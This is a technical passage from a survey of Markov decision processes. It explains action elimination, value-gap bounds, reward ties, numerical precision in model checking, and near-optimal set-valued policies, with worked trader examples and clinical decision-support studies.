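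When actions tie, the test still eventually eliminates every forbidden action, because the bounds converge to V* and every forbidden action has a positive gap. But we can never confirm from the bounds that the elimination is complete, because two actions that remain after a million updates may tie, or one may be worse by less than the current error.

### Discarding actions until an exact solution remains

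Graur and colleagues get around this by combining approximate values with the exact evaluation of single policies. Each round of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Pick a policy π that uses only the actions still in play, and evaluate it exactly.
2. Compute values v whose error e is small compared with what π loses.
3. Discard every action whose advantage under v is below −e(1 + γ).
4. If the round has discarded nothing, return π. Otherwise start again.

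The second step ensures that each round makes progress. Let ℓ be the most that π loses in any state. A policy's loss is a discounted sum of the gaps of its actions, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so at least one action of π has a gap of (1 − γ)ℓ or more. The algorithm makes e no larger than (1 − γ)ℓ / (3(1 + γ)). Then 2e(1 + γ) is at most two thirds of (1 − γ)ℓ, which is less than that action's gap, so the test is certain to detect the action. The algorithm doesn't know ℓ, so it uses the largest improvement that π could make by changing one action, which is never more than ℓ.

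If π is optimal, no improvement is possible and e is zero. The values are then exact, and the round discards every remaining forbidden action. So when a round discards nothing, the remaining actions are exactly the permitted ones, including any that tie for best. The paper presents this as a way to find one optimal policy, but the discarded actions also form the complete forbidden set.

Suppose the trader's first-round policy is to sell at the Farm and sell cheap at the Market. The largest one-step improvement is 1, from selling dear, so e is 0.1/5.7, or about 0.018. The test is then certain to detect any gap above about 0.07, and it discards all three forbidden actions in this round. Only one policy is left for the second round, which discards nothing.

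Gaps in larger problems can differ by many orders of magnitude, and a round may then discard only one action. If the policy π is chosen arbitrarily, the number of rounds is at most proportional to the total number of state-action pairs. Graur and colleagues show that it is better to choose π at random from all the remaining policies. Each round discards every action whose gap is at least as large as that of π's worst action, so a typical random choice also rules out many other policies. They prove that the number of remaining policies at least halves in expectation each round. With S states and A state-action pairs, the expected number of rounds is therefore of order S log A. For 100 states with 50 actions each, reducing the initial 50¹⁰⁰ policies to one takes about 564 halvings, while discarding actions one at a time could take 4,900 rounds.

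### When value iteration has found the best actions

Value iteration is simpler than either exact method, and each update multiplies its error by at most γ. It generally never reaches V* exactly, but its greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest current estimate in each state, can become optimal after a few updates. In the trader example, with all estimates starting at zero, selling has the highest estimate at the Farm after the first update because it earns 1 immediately. The second update accounts for the 3 earned at the Market, which raises the estimate for travelling to 2.7, and the greedy policy is optimal from then on.

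The usual, far more conservative guarantee is that the greedy policy is optimal once every estimate differs from its true value by less than half the smallest positive gap. The trader's smallest positive gap is 1 and the initial error is 3, so this guarantee requires 3 × 0.9ᵏ < 0.5, which takes 18 updates.

Lee sharpens this by separating the error shared by all the estimates from the error that differs between them. The shared error does not affect the ranking of the actions, so Lee measures how far the estimates are from the true action values plus some constant. Once that distance is below half the smallest positive gap, the greedy policy is optimal and stays optimal. The shared error may shrink only at the rate γ, but the differences can shrink faster if the process mixes well, meaning roughly that different starting points soon lead to the same states. Policies that cycle with a fixed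 period, or that trap the agent in one of several separate groups of states, can prevent this speed-up. In a numerical example with three states and γ = 0.95, the differences settled faster than the values.

All of these guarantees depend on the smallest positive gap, which nobody knows before solving the problem. For an MDP written out in exact numbers, *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) cites a result that one can instead compute in advance a number of updates after which an action that looks best is optimal. That number can be exponentially large in the size of the problem when the discount factor is very close to 1, so it's usually more practical to run MacQueen's test during the updates.

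### Unknown environments

So far the transition probabilities and rewards have been known. A learning agent has to estimate them from experience, which adds statistical error. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) extends elimination to this case by replacing the bounds on V* with confidence bounds on Q*.

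They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and some Rmax, so that no value exceeds Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ). Let n(s, a) be the number of times the agent has taken a in s, and let R̂ and P̂ be the average reward and the observed frequencies of the next states. After t steps in total, the upper estimate solves

Upper(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Upper(s′, a′) + Vmax √( ln(c t² |S| |A| / δ) / n(s, a) )

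where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, c is a constant and δ is the risk of error that we are willing to accept. The lower estimate solves the same equation with the square-root term subtracted. That term shrinks as the agent gathers more samples of the action. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true Q* lies between the two estimates for every state, every action and every time t.

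The agent drops an action when the action's upper estimate is below the highest lower estimate in the same state. This is MacQueen's test, except that the result holds with probability 1 − δ instead of with certainty. The agent stops when the two estimates are close for every remaining action. Its policy is then probably close to optimal, though it may still include forbidden actions with small gaps.

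To estimate how many samples this takes, suppose the trader knows that a sale ends the process but has to learn everything else, and tries all five actions equally often. If b is the square-root term, the upper estimate for selling at the Farm is 1 + b and the lower estimate for travelling is 2.7 − 1.9b, so the trader can drop selling once b is below about 0.59. With δ = 0.05 and c = 4, that takes roughly 85,000 tries of each action, even though this world has no randomness, because the bounds have to allow for it. The number is large mostly because Vmax is 30. The formula allows for a reward of 3 at every step forever, although no trader can earn more than 3 in total.

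In practice, elimination can still greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for Reinforcement Learning* (2003), an earlier version of the work, compares ordinary Q-learning, which updates estimates of Q* directly from experience, with a version that eliminates actions. In experiments on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 50 actions per state, the version with elimination reached the same precision with about half the samples when each action could lead to only three states, and with about 40 per cent fewer when each action could lead to any state.

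### How hard the problem is

The forbidden actions of a discounted MDP are easy to compute when every state, action, reward and probability is listed explicitly. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that linear programming solves such MDPs in polynomial time for any discount factor. Computing the gaps afterwards adds little computation. Yinyu Ye's work gives a stronger guarantee for a fixed discount factor, where the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states and actions, not on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

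The choice of method matters when γ may be arbitrarily close to 1. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) constructs deterministic problems, with at most two actions per state, on which Howard's policy iteration takes exponentially many rounds. The successive policies encode the binary numbers in counting order. The slowdown comes from switching all the states at once. A variant that switches only the state with the largest improvement, and then re-evaluates, solves every deterministic problem in polynomial time.

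Problems with a deadline can be much harder. The forbidden actions depend on how many steps remain. With one step left at the Farm, the trader should sell, and travelling is forbidden because there is no time to sell at the Market. With two steps left, travelling is worth 2.7 and selling is forbidden. Balaji and colleagues study whether a given action is optimal as the first step when H steps remain. Working backwards from the deadline to find out takes H rounds, which is practical when H is small. But a deadline of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down, so the number of rounds can be exponential in the length of the input.

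Balaji and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in general, because the problem is EXPTIME-complete when H is written in binary. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. They show that an MDP with a long deadline can imitate any such computation, so determining whether the first action is optimal also determines how the computation ends. This settled a question open since a 1987 paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. In the infinite discounted problem, the set of forbidden actions is the same at all times, and a polynomial-time method can find it.

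Computing the forbidden actions is harder still when the agent can't observe its state directly. The agent then has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and an action has a separate gap at each of infinitely many beliefs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning under partial observation is PSPACE-complete even for short deadlines, so there is probably no polynomial-time method. For an infinite horizon, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy achieves more than a given value, even with discounting. Discounting still allows approximation, because rewards far in the future hardly count. If an action has a positive gap at a given belief, we can therefore prove that it is forbidden there by planning far enough ahead.

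## Ties, and rewards that forbid nothing

A reward forbids fewer actions when more actions tie for best. If all actions tie in every state, it forbids none. This happens with the zero reward, but also with many rewards that look deliberately designed.

### Rewards that make every action optimal

A reward forbids no action anywhere exactly when some function V of the states satisfies

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

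for every state s and action a. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, gives a short proof. Suppose first that the reward forbids nothing. Every gap is then zero, so V*(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) for every action, and moving the last term to the other side gives the formula with V = V*.

Now suppose the formula holds for some V. Then the bracket on the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation equals V(s) for every action, so the maximum is also V(s) and V solves the equation. The only solution is V*, so every action value equals V*(s) and every gap is zero.

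Setting V to 0 gives the zero reward, and setting it to c/(1 − γ) everywhere gives a constant reward of c. Any other choice of V works too. For the trader, take γ = 0.9, V(Farm) = 1, V(Market) = 2 and a value of 0 for the end:

| State | Action | Reward | Discounted value of what follows | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | travel | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Farm | sell | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Farm | discard | 1 | 0 | 1 |
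| Market | sell dear | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Market | sell cheap | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All six deterministic policies are optimal under this reward, so it does not discourage travelling. The 0.8 penalty for the journey exactly cancels the advantage of being at the Market.

The same cancellation happens at every step of a longer process. Without chance events, a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

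[V(s₀) − γ V(s₁)] + γ [V(s₁) − γ V(s₂)] + … = V(s₀)

because each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the route. An infinite path has no end point, so here only the start matters. With chance events, the same holds for the expected return.

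The cancellation depends on the transitions as well as the rewards. If the trader reaches the Market only 80 per cent of the time, travelling is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.64, and the same reward forbids it.

Constant rewards are also easy to get wrong, because a constant forbids nothing only if it continues in the end state. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each of the trader's five actions and 0 in the end state. Travelling then has a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and selling at the Farm has a return of 1, so the reward forbids selling there. A reward of −1 for each action forbids travelling instead.

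### How many such rewards there are

The formula turns each function V into a different reward, because V is always the optimal value function of the reward it produces. The formula is also linear in V. So the rewards that forbid nothing form a subspace with one dimension per state, inside a space with one dimension per state-action pair. On a grid of 100 cells with four actions in each, the subspace has 100 dimensions out of 400. For the trader, if the end state's reward stays at 0, it has two out of five, since we can choose V(Farm) and V(Market) freely.

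*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward trivial if all policies have the same value. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards times its discounted visit frequencies. A lemma in the paper shows that if the agent can reach all |S| states and has |A| actions in each, these frequencies can vary in |S|(|A| − 1) independent directions. A trivial reward must be perpendicular to all of these directions, so the trivial rewards form a space of |S||A| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S| dimensions, the same count as before.

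### Why a random reward has no ties

The rewards that forbid nothing form a subspace of lower dimension, which has no volume, so a reward function drawn at random almost surely forbids something. If we draw the reward for each state-action pair from a continuous distribution, the reward function almost surely forbids all but one action in each state.

To see why, fix a deterministic policy π, a state s and an action b that π doesn't take there. If π is optimal and b ties with π's own action, then

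r(s, b) = V^π(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, b) V^π(s′).

The right-hand side depends only on the rewards of the actions that π takes. Once we have drawn those rewards, exactly one value of r(s, b) produces the tie, and under a continuous distribution any single value has probability zero. Every tie for best arises this way for some π, s and b, and a finite MDP has finitely many such combinations, so the probability that any tie occurs is zero. For the trader with the original Market prices, only a Farm price of exactly 2.7 produces a tie.

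*Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that maximise their average reward. Adding smooth random noise to any reward makes the best actions unique with probability one.

We can also fix the reward and draw the environment at random. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, take any non-constant reward that depends only on the state and treat the transition probabilities as variables. The difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of those probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. They rule out the first case by constructing an environment in which one policy does better than the other. Almost every environment therefore has a single optimal policy.

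### Why designed rewards tie anyway

People reuse round numbers in rewards and favor symmetric environments rather than drawing either at random, and these choices can create ties. In an empty five-by-five grid with reliable moves and a reward only for reaching one corner, two moves tie in each of the 16 cells outside the goal's row and column, because both lie on a shortest route. That gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of best moves.

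Sparse rewards, which are given only for reaching a goal, also create ties wherever the goal is out of reach. A robot stuck in a pit gets 0 whatever it does next, so the reward permits every action there, including ones the designer would hate. Skalse and colleagues mention a milder case, in which the agent can get around an obstacle in several ways that take it through different states but earn the same reward.

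Some actions are duplicates, such as two buttons that do the same thing. If the reward depends only on the current state, two actions with identical transitions earn the same reward now and lead to the same future. They tie under every such reward, so none can forbid just one of them.

The trader's world has two such pairs. Selling and discarding at the Farm both lead to the end, as do both sales at the Market. A reward on states alone can therefore never forbid selling cheap, and it can forbid selling at the Farm only if it also forbids discarding. Suppose the Farm, the Market and the end give rewards of F, M and E per step. At the Farm, travelling is better than the other two actions when M > E and worse when M < E. When M = E, the reward forbids nothing, however large F is, because the trader receives F at the Farm whichever action is taken.

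This doesn't contradict the result of Harwood and colleagues, because their exceptions include environments with duplicate actions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states a version that allows for duplicates. For any given discount factor and starting state, almost every reward on states has a single optimal pattern of visits to the states (visit distribution), though several actions may produce it.

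A designer who wants to forbid one of two duplicate actions can let the reward depend on the action, as the trader's original reward does. Alternatively, the designer can record the difference in the state, for example by replacing the single end state with "sold dear", "sold cheap" and "discarded".

Some behaviour is optimal only when there is a tie. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent can stay in either of two states or cross to the other. If one state has a higher reward, the agent should go there and stay. Alternating between the states forever is optimal only if both have the same reward.

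### What ties do in practice

A solver returns only one of the tied policies, and which one can depend on where it started. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) describes the usual form of policy iteration, which changes an action only for a strictly better one. On the trader's reward from the table above, it returns whatever policy it started with. One run would make it look as if the reward forbids travelling, and another as if it forbids selling, although both runs return optimal policies. Any checker that assumes a unique optimal policy has the same problem.

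Rounding can also break a tie. Suppose the trader can sell for 11.7 at the Farm or for 13 at the Market, with γ = 0.9. Since 0.9 × 13 = 11.7, selling at the Farm ties with travelling to the Market. But standard 64-bit arithmetic stores 0.9 and 11.7 as nearby binary fractions and computes the product as 11.700000000000001. A program that checks for a positive gap then wrongly reports that the reward forbids selling at the Farm.

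The opposite error happens too. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) tested three model checkers, programs that verify properties of models such as MDPs. They had to check whether the probability of reaching a certain state was at most ½. The true probability was ½ + 10⁻¹⁸, so the correct answer was no, but 64-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly ½. PRISM and Storm both returned yes in their default settings. Storm was still wrong when set to use an algorithm with guaranteed error bounds, because the guarantee did not account for rounding. Both were right when they used exact fractions.

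Even with perfect arithmetic, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can break a tie. Batra takes any optimal policy and adds a bonus ε > 0 to the reward of each action it takes. The policy's value rises by ε/(1 − γ) in every state, and the gap of every other action rises by ε, so the policy becomes the only optimal one. In the trader's tied example, a bonus of 0.001 for selling at the Farm, for selling dear at the Market and for each step in the end state makes the reward forbid the other three actions. Giving the same bonus to the actions of a different policy would make the reward forbid a different set of three.

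Small enough changes to the reward can add prohibitions by breaking ties, but they can't remove existing ones. If no reward changes by more than δ, then V* and Q* each change by at most δ/(1 − γ), so a gap changes by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The smallest positive gap under the trader's original reward is 1, so all three prohibitions remain if each reward changes by less than 0.05.

This fragility is a bigger problem for an agent that learns its environment from data. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) give an example in which one policy earns an average of 2 per step and another earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. The agent can never confirm that θ is exactly zero, however much data it collects. Boone and Tuynman prove that a learning algorithm can stop in finite time with a guaranteed bound on its error probability only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman equations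 for average reward.

Their own algorithm treats every action whose estimated gap is at most ε as a possible tie, and shrinks ε in proportion to t^(−1/4) as the number of steps t grows. The probability that it recommends a suboptimal policy falls to zero, but when there are ties, it can never certify its recommendation.

### Telling a tie from a small gap

The most direct remedy is again to compute with exact fractions. The discount factor must be entered as 9/10, because exact arithmetic on the binary approximation of 0.9 would still break the tie between 11.7 and 13.

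Value iteration is poorly suited to exact arithmetic, because with γ = 9/10 each update can add another digit to the denominators. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes two alternatives. One is policy iteration, using Gaussian elimination to solve the equations exactly. The other finds an approximate solution, then sharpens it to the exact fractions.

Giro (2012), in *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking*, also starts from an approximation. Giro converts a policy found with ordinary arithmetic into a starting point for a linear program, then solves the program exactly from there. If the policy is already optimal, the exact solver only has to confirm it; otherwise, it goes on to find a better one. In Giro's experiments, this was significantly faster than starting the exact solver from its default point. Even so, Hartmanns notes that exact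 methods only work for relatively small models.

A second remedy is to prove that a positive gap can't be very small. If the trader's prices are in whole cents and γ = 0.9, every action value is a multiple of 0.001, so every gap is too. If our estimate of a gap is off by less than 0.0005, we can therefore round it to the nearest multiple of 0.001 to get the exact gap, and we can safely call any estimate below 0.0005 a tie.

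Littman and colleagues use the same idea for any MDP with rational inputs. The optimal values are fractions of at most B* bits, where B* grows only polynomially with the size of the input. They conclude that any policy within 1/2^(B*+1) of optimal must be optimal. For a large problem, applying this test can require far more precision than the sixteen or so digits of ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

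A bound of this kind must depend on how many digits the inputs have. With a Farm price of 2.6999, selling had a gap of 0.0001, and adding more nines makes the gap as small as we like. Graur and colleagues, whose algorithm discards actions until an exact solution remains, likewise say that no target accuracy expressed in terms of the problem's parameters is known to be enough.

Zhong and Ye prove that, in deterministic problems with whole-number rewards, two actions can tie under a given policy at a discount factor γ close enough to 1 only if they tie at every discount factor. The difference between the two action values is a polynomial in γ with whole-number coefficients, divided by a positive number. Zhong and Ye rewrite this polynomial in powers of 1 − γ. Unless the polynomial is zero for every γ, its first nonzero coefficient in this form is at least 1 in size, and the others are bounded.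 When γ is close enough to 1, the later terms are too small to cancel the first, so the two values differ.

When neither remedy is practical, a program can report "undecided". It computes a lower and an upper bound on each action value, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the true value stays between them. It then applies MacQueen's test. If more than one action remains in a state, those actions are undecided. In the example with prices of 11.7 and 13, the bounds for selling and travelling overlap, so the program would report both as undecided rather than wrongly report one as forbidden.

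Hartmanns built this kind of rounding into a model checker, and observed that none of the three programs tested appeared to check for undecided cases. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) proves that an implementation with directed rounding is correct. Earlier verified programs used infinite-precision arithmetic and were too slow to compete with ordinary solvers.

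An undecided action may still be forbidden, but its gap can't exceed the highest upper bound in its state minus its own lower bound. If that difference is 10⁻¹², taking the action once and then acting optimally loses at most 10⁻¹².

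## Near-optimal policies and the action gap

An action with a gap of 0.0001 is as forbidden as one with a gap of 100. This is too strict for many purposes, because learning algorithms rarely reach the exact optimum and people often don't mind a small loss. We can instead require only that a policy be ε-optimal, meaning that its value is within ε of the optimal value from every state, and ask which actions the reward still rules out.

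A policy's loss is the expected discounted sum of the gaps of the actions it takes. This is a version of the performance difference lemma, which *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) credits to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. For an ε-optimal policy, the sum is at most ε from every state. Whether a policy is ε-optimal therefore depends on how often it takes each action and with what probability, as well as on the action's gap.

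### Once, every time, or with some probability

A policy with memory can take action a in state s once and act optimally from then on. Only one term of the sum is then positive, so the policy loses exactly the gap of a when it starts in s, and at most that much when it starts elsewhere. If the gap is above ε, taking a with certainty loses more than ε from s. A policy that can deviate once can therefore take a in s and stay within ε of optimal if and only if the gap is at most ε.

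With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the trader can now sell cheap at the Market, where the gap is exactly 1. The trader still cannot sell at the Farm (a gap of 1.7) or discard (a gap of 2.7).

The rule is looser if only the value from one start state counts. Selling cheap lowers the value from the Farm by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so a tolerance of 0.95 allows it for a trader who starts at the Farm, but not for one who starts at the Market.

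Most policies in reinforcement learning are stationary, meaning they depend only on the current state. A stationary deterministic policy that takes action a in state s takes it on every visit to s. If the policy acts optimally everywhere else, its loss from s is the gap of a times the expected discounted number of visits to s, including the first. That number is at least 1 and at most 1/(1 − γ), so the loss lies between the gap and the gap divided by 1 − γ.

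The trader's losses are all at the lower end because the trader never returns to a state. A loss can reach the upper end if the trader can also wait at the Farm, which earns 0 and leads back to the Farm. Waiting once before travelling is worth 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43, so waiting has a gap of 0.27. But a trader who always waits loses the full 2.7, which is 0.27/(1 − 0.9). With ε = 1, a trader with memory can wait four times before travelling, for a loss of 0.93, but a stationary deterministic policy can't wait at all.

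To find the exact loss from always taking a in s, we can delete the other actions in s and solve the MDP again. The drop in the value of s is the smallest loss of any stationary deterministic policy that takes a in s. We only need this extra computation when the gap is between (1 − γ)ε and ε, because an action with a smaller gap always fits within the tolerance and one with a larger gap never does.

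A random policy can take any action and still be near-optimal, as long as it takes that action rarely enough. Suppose the trader sells at the Farm with probability p and otherwise acts optimally. The loss is 1.7p, which is at most 1 when p is at most about 0.59. If the trader instead waits with probability p on each visit, the loss over repeated visits is 0.27p/(1 − 0.9p), which is at most 1 when p is at most about 0.85.

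| State | Action | Gap | Fits ε = 1 if taken once | Fits ε = 1 if taken on every visit | Highest probability per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | wait | 0.27 | yes | no | 0.85 |
| Farm | sell | 1.7 | no | no | 0.59 |
| Farm | discard | 2.7 | no | no | 0.37 |
| Market | sell cheap | 1 | yes | yes | 1 |

A stationary policy that takes a positive-gap action with probability p, and is otherwise optimal, loses between p × gap and p × gap/(1 − γ). The loss is therefore at most ε when p is at most (1 − γ)ε/gap, and more than ε when p is above ε/gap. So if stochastic policies are allowed, near-optimality limits how often a policy can take an action but doesn't exclude any action.

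### Small losses add up

Each row of the table assumes that the policy is optimal everywhere else. This assumption doesn't matter under exact optimality, because any combination of permitted actions is optimal. But when a policy only has to be optimal to within a tolerance, the losses from all its deviations count toward the same tolerance.

Suppose the trader can also reach the Market by ferry, for a fare of 0.6, and the lower price at the Market is 2.4 instead of 2. Taking the ferry and accepting the lower price each have a gap of 0.6, so either is acceptable on its own with ε = 1. A trader who takes the ferry and then accepts the lower price loses 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14, which is more than ε.

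The probabilities of different actions share the allowance in the same way. In the original example, a trader who always sells cheap at the Market loses 0.9 by travelling there from the Farm. If this trader sells at the Farm with probability p, the total loss is 1.7p + 0.9(1 − p). This must stay within the allowance of 1, so p can't exceed 0.125. For a trader who always sells dear at the Market, the limit was 0.59.

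We can make every combination safe by using a much lower threshold. Tang and colleagues prove that if every action has a gap of at most δ, no combination of them loses more than δ/(1 − γ). To guarantee a loss of at most ε, we can therefore exclude every action with a gap above (1 − γ)ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this threshold is 0.1, which again excludes selling cheap, along with the ferry and waiting. A trader who acts at most twice doesn't need a threshold this strict, since 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53, is enough.

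### Sets of actions that are safe in any combination

Milani Fard and Pineau (2011), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, choose the actions jointly instead of applying one threshold. They were designing decision support for doctors, who may know things about a patient that the model leaves out, such as a preference about side effects. They wanted a program that would let doctors use this knowledge by offering several treatments instead of one, while still guaranteeing a good result whichever ones the doctor picked.

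Their "non-deterministic policy", which Tang and colleagues call a set-valued policy, gives each state a non-empty set of actions Π(s). It doesn't assign probabilities to them. Its value is the value under the worst choices the user could make:

Q^Π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^Π(s′)

V^Π(s) = the smallest Q^Π(s, a) among the actions a in Π(s)

To compute V^Π, we keep only the actions in the sets, reverse the sign of every reward and solve the resulting MDP. Its optimal policy makes the worst allowed choices for the original reward, so negating its value gives V^Π. We can therefore check a proposed collection of sets with any ordinary MDP solver.

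With the ferry and the lower price of 2.4, one collection within ε = 1 includes both the road and the ferry at the Farm, but only the high price at the Market. Another includes only the road at the Farm, but both prices at the Market. Adding any other action to either collection would allow a loss greater than ε, and so would combining them, since their union allows the loss of 1.14. There is therefore no longer a single set of excluded actions, because whether the ferry is acceptable depends on which prices the trader may choose at the Market.

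Milani Fard and Pineau use a relative tolerance, which requires V^Π(s) to be at least (1 − ζ)V*(s) in every state. They define a "conservative" policy that is unique and that every largest possible collection includes. It admits an action if

r(s, a) + γ(1 − ζ) Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s).

This assumes that later choices use up the whole tolerance. Rearranging shows that the conservative policy admits an action when its gap is at most ζ/(1 − ζ) times its immediate reward. An action with no immediate reward is therefore admitted only if its gap is zero, which makes the policy very restrictive when rewards come only at the end.

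Milani Fard and Pineau give two methods for finding the collection with the most state-action pairs. The first is an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each pair. The second starts from the conservative policy and adds pairs one at a time. Adding an action never raises the worst-case value, so once a collection fails, the search can skip every larger collection containing it. Both methods can take exponential time. They suspected that the problem is NP-complete but had no proof.

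Milani Fard and Pineau tested the search on data from a depression trial with more than 4,000 patients. Each state combined the treatment step with one of four ranges of symptom severity. There were 19 treatments, and the reward was 1 for remission. At the second treatment step, the search kept one treatment in each severity range at zero tolerance and two to four at a tolerance of 2 per cent. It took 1.4 seconds at zero tolerance and about two minutes at 2 per cent. The worst-case guarantee assumes the estimated model is exact, and they left the statistical uncertainty to future work.

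A second experiment tested whether people make good use of the sets. Players on Amazon Mechanical Turk moved through a version of Wikipedia by clicking on words. They had ten attempts to reach as many pages containing a target word as possible. Some players saw highlighted words from a set-valued policy with a 10 per cent tolerance.

| Target word | Average hits, computer alone | People alone | People with hints |
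|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 |

The hints made a statistically significant difference for the first three words but not for "animal", where the computer did much worse than people. Three other target words had too little data. The hints were suggestions, and players could still click on other words, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the policy excludes an action altogether.

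### Learning the sets from patient records

Tang and colleagues adapted the idea for settings where the transition probabilities are unknown. They also argued for a relative tolerance, because a fixed loss that is acceptable for a healthy patient may be devastating for a very sick one, whose optimal value is already low.

A relative tolerance also has a problem, because it depends on where the reward scale puts zero. If we add 1 to every reward in the trader's example, including the end state's, every action value rises by 10, so the gaps and the forbidden actions stay the same. But a tolerance of 25 per cent at the Farm grows from 0.675 to 3.175, enough to let the trader discard the goods. The definition also requires V* to be non-negative.

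The simplest way to build the sets is to keep every action whose Q* is at least (1 − ζ)V*. Tang and colleagues point out that this fails because Q* measures the value of an action followed by optimal behaviour. In the ferry example with ζ = 0.25, the ferry passes with a Q* of 2.1 against a threshold of 2.025, and the lower price passes with 2.4 against 2.25. A policy that takes both actions is worth only 1.56 from the Farm.

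Their "near-greedy" method uses the value of the sets themselves:

Π(s) = all actions a with Q^Π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s)

If the process never returns to a state, we can work backwards from the end. At the Market both prices qualify, so its worst-case value is 2.4. The Farm is then worth 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 by road, which is still above 2.025, but only 1.56 by ferry, so the ferry is excluded. Because the method settles later choices first, it allows the loss in value at the Market rather than at the Farm. Tang and colleagues prove that for processes without loops or negative rewards, exactly one collection of sets satisfies the equation, and that their learning algorithm converges to it.

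With loops, there may be no solution. In an example from the paper's appendix, the discount factor is 0.9 and ζ is 0.2. An agent can finish now for a reward of 1, or step back to an earlier state and return. If the set excludes stepping back, stepping back once is worth 0.81, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the action belongs in the set. If the set includes it, the agent might step back on every visit and never finish, which is worth 0, so the action doesn't belong.

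For their clinical test, Tang and colleagues used records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 2,883 died in hospital. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and considered 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, half the states had more than one acceptable action, and healthier states had more alternatives on average.

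Two statistical estimators give values of 84.3 and 89.7 for the set-valued policy, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for the estimated optimal policy. The average observed under the patients' actual doctors was 73.1. Tang and colleagues warn that methods for estimating the value of an untried policy from old records have significant limitations. These estimates also assume a policy that spreads probability over the acceptable actions, so they don't measure the worst case.

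The learned sets sometimes listed very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that patients who receive such doses may be so ill that the choice hardly affects survival. Even if that is right, a small gap means only that two actions lead to similar expected reward, and they can still differ in anything the reward omits.

### Sets built around how people choose

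The worst-case guarantee assumes that the user might always pick the worst action on offer. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) instead measure how people actually choose. Their system rescales an AI agent's scores for the actions in each state to run from 0 to 1, adds a small random boost to every score except the best, and lets the person choose only from actions within ε of the best. They then search for the ε that gives people the highest average reward.

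In their experiment, 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. With the best setting, players scored about 30 per cent higher than those playing without help and over 2 per cent higher than the AI agent. The evidence for the action sets is that people tend to choose well from them, but a player who chose badly throughout could lose far more than ε. Thresholding Q* has the same weakness, because both methods build the sets from scores in one state at a time.

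*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) addresses statistical uncertainty in a single treatment decision, where losses can't accumulate over time. One of its methods computes lower and upper confidence bounds on each treatment's expected outcome and keeps every treatment whose upper bound is at least the highest lower bound. MacQueen used the same comparison to eliminate actions. The method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the set contains at least one optimal treatment, but the set may also contain worse ones that the data can't yet rule out.

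Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues' sets can be large because treatments are equally good or because there isn't enough data, whereas Milani Fard and Pineau's sets grow with the loss the designer accepts. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues judge a set by the average outcome under a model of the person choosing from it, such as a doctor who picks at random or follows past prescribing habits. They applied their methods to trauma care and in-vitro fertilisation.

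### Why the action gap matters for learning

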